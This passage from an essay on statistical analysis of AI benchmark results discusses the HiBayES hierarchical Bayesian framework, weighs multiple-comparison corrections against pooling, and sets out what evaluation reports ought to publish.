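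The regressions also estimated how difficult each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were the most difficult for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, the models averaged about 83% each. One task consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question (data noise) on the table problems, and more between attempts at the same question (prediction noise) on the arguments. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the first task and from repeated runs on the second.

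*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework and software that AISI developed for this kind of analysis. The framework arranges results in levels, with questions inside benchmarks, benchmarks inside domains such as coding and reasoning, and domains inside models. In one example, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two of four benchmarks, according to both ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical analysis. The benchmarks had 257 to 3,498 questions each, and pooling changes little when each group has this much data.

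In another of their examples, the right overall score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is about halfway between the two domain scores. The plain average is the right figure for a claim about that mix of questions, though Luettgau and colleagues regard it as an overestimate. An evaluator who wants both domains to count equally could just average the two scores.

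The framework's main attraction is that it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, but this stability comes partly from the analyst's assumptions. In the two examples above, the prior distribution makes a spread between domains of more than 0.2 in log-odds unlikely, which is about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. Those examples had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed the prior. With a spread of 0.1, however, a model that averaged 50% and answered 8 of 10 questions correctly in one domain would get an estimate of about 51% for that domain. An evaluator with little data should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

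Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing models can also mislead. They conclude that two models differ if their intervals do not overlap, and that they perform equally if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose model A answers 5,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and model B answers 5 of 10. A's interval runs from 49% to 51% and B's from 23% to 77%, so the rule would declare them equal even though B was asked only ten questions. The Bayesian method does not require this rule. The software produces thousands of plausible values for each model's score, and subtracting one model's values from the other's, pair by pair, gives an interval for the difference.

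The same applies to their last example, in which they varied how much reasoning two OpenAI models did on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but on hard tasks the interval included zero, and they conclude that reasoning was not effective there. They report no interval for the difference between the effects on hard and easy tasks, which is needed to tell whether reasoning helped o1 less on hard ones. The example is more convincing in showing that the chance of success varied by task. Models mostly passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten, and a regression that gave each task its own probability of success fitted the data much better than one that did not.

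### The case for correction and the case for pooling

Gelman and colleagues argue that corrections solve the wrong problem. Two groups or two policies hardly ever have exactly the same effect, so they worry less about finding a difference where none exists than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. Corrections widen the intervals around exaggerated estimates without changing the estimates, and this makes real effects harder to detect. Pooling reduces the exaggeration. In their example, a programme for premature babies ran at eight sites, and its effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without correction, six with false-discovery control and five with Bonferroni. Pooling moved the eight estimates towards each other, on the reasoning that each site's results are informative about the others.

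The argument fits AI evaluation well in one respect. Two different models almost never have exactly equal refusal rates, so strict false positives are rare, but the gaps measured in small subgroups are often exaggerated.

But the benefit extends only to the effects that the regression pools. *HiBayES* presents hierarchical models as removing the need for corrections, and *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study that compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, omits a correction for the same reason. Its random effects are for participants and for the conclusions they rated, so estimates for individual participants are pooled. Comparisons between laypeople, scientists and language models are not pooled unless the kind of reader is also a random effect. The study also gives a better reason for omitting the correction, which is that the researchers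 had registered their analyses in advance. Mandujano Reyes treated the models as fixed effects and therefore still corrected the comparisons between them.

Corrections require few assumptions. Holm's guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the true differences, and a reader can check the calculation from a list of p-values. These properties matter when the evaluator has an interest in the result, since a developer could choose a prior or a set of groups that shrinks an embarrassing gap. Pooling also changes the estimates most for the groups with the least data. If a model really does fail speakers of a rare language, and the test includes only 30 prompts in that language, pooling will make the failure look smaller.

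Both methods make it easier to miss a real problem in one group, which in a safety test may be a worse mistake than a false alarm. An evaluator who screens 20 groups for harm can set a lenient threshold, then use fresh prompts to retest every group that exceeds it. If a public claim will rest on a few comparisons, it makes sense to name them in advance and apply Holm's procedure only to those. Pooled estimates are better for a table of many subgroups that readers will scan for high and low values, especially with the unpooled rates beside them.

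Some claims about many groups need no correction. Suppose a developer says that a new version is no less safe in any of ten languages, and requires it to pass a non-inferiority test at the 5% level in each one. If it is unacceptably worse in at least one language, it will pass that language's test at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%. However, requiring it to pass every test reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the ten are independent, a new version that is non-inferior in every language will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

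### What a report has to publish

Readers can test any difference in a report if they have one row of data for each answer. The table that Chandrahas's software uses has columns for the item, the model and the mark, with optional columns for the subgroup and the run number. Clustering and pairing across subgroups also require a column for the template or passage, and a column for the judge lets readers check the marking. Developers who want to keep the questions secret because they are hazardous or might leak into training data can replace them with code numbers, since the tests need only the marks.

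If even that is impossible, a report can still include:

- the number of items and clusters in every subgroup, and the score of every model in each;
- for each pair of models, how many items went each way when they disagreed;
- an SE or a 95% interval for every difference that the text mentions, including differences between gaps;
- the unadjusted p-values and the number of comparisons made, including those left out of the report, so that readers can apply their own correction.

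*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, by Arawjo, criticises Scale AI and Anthropic for poorly labelled error bars. Scale AI reports a score plus or minus an unexplained number, and Anthropic said of one set of results only that it computed the bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, that method measures prediction noise but not data noise. In January 2026, NIST requested comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, and one of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

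Academic papers rarely test differences at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of them (about 71 papers) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that tested a difference between two models may be lower, because a paper that only put error bars on each score would count. Most papers were judged by only one reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The sample excludes reports that AI companies publish themselves. Bean and colleagues recommend that every new benchmark report its sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all its main scores.
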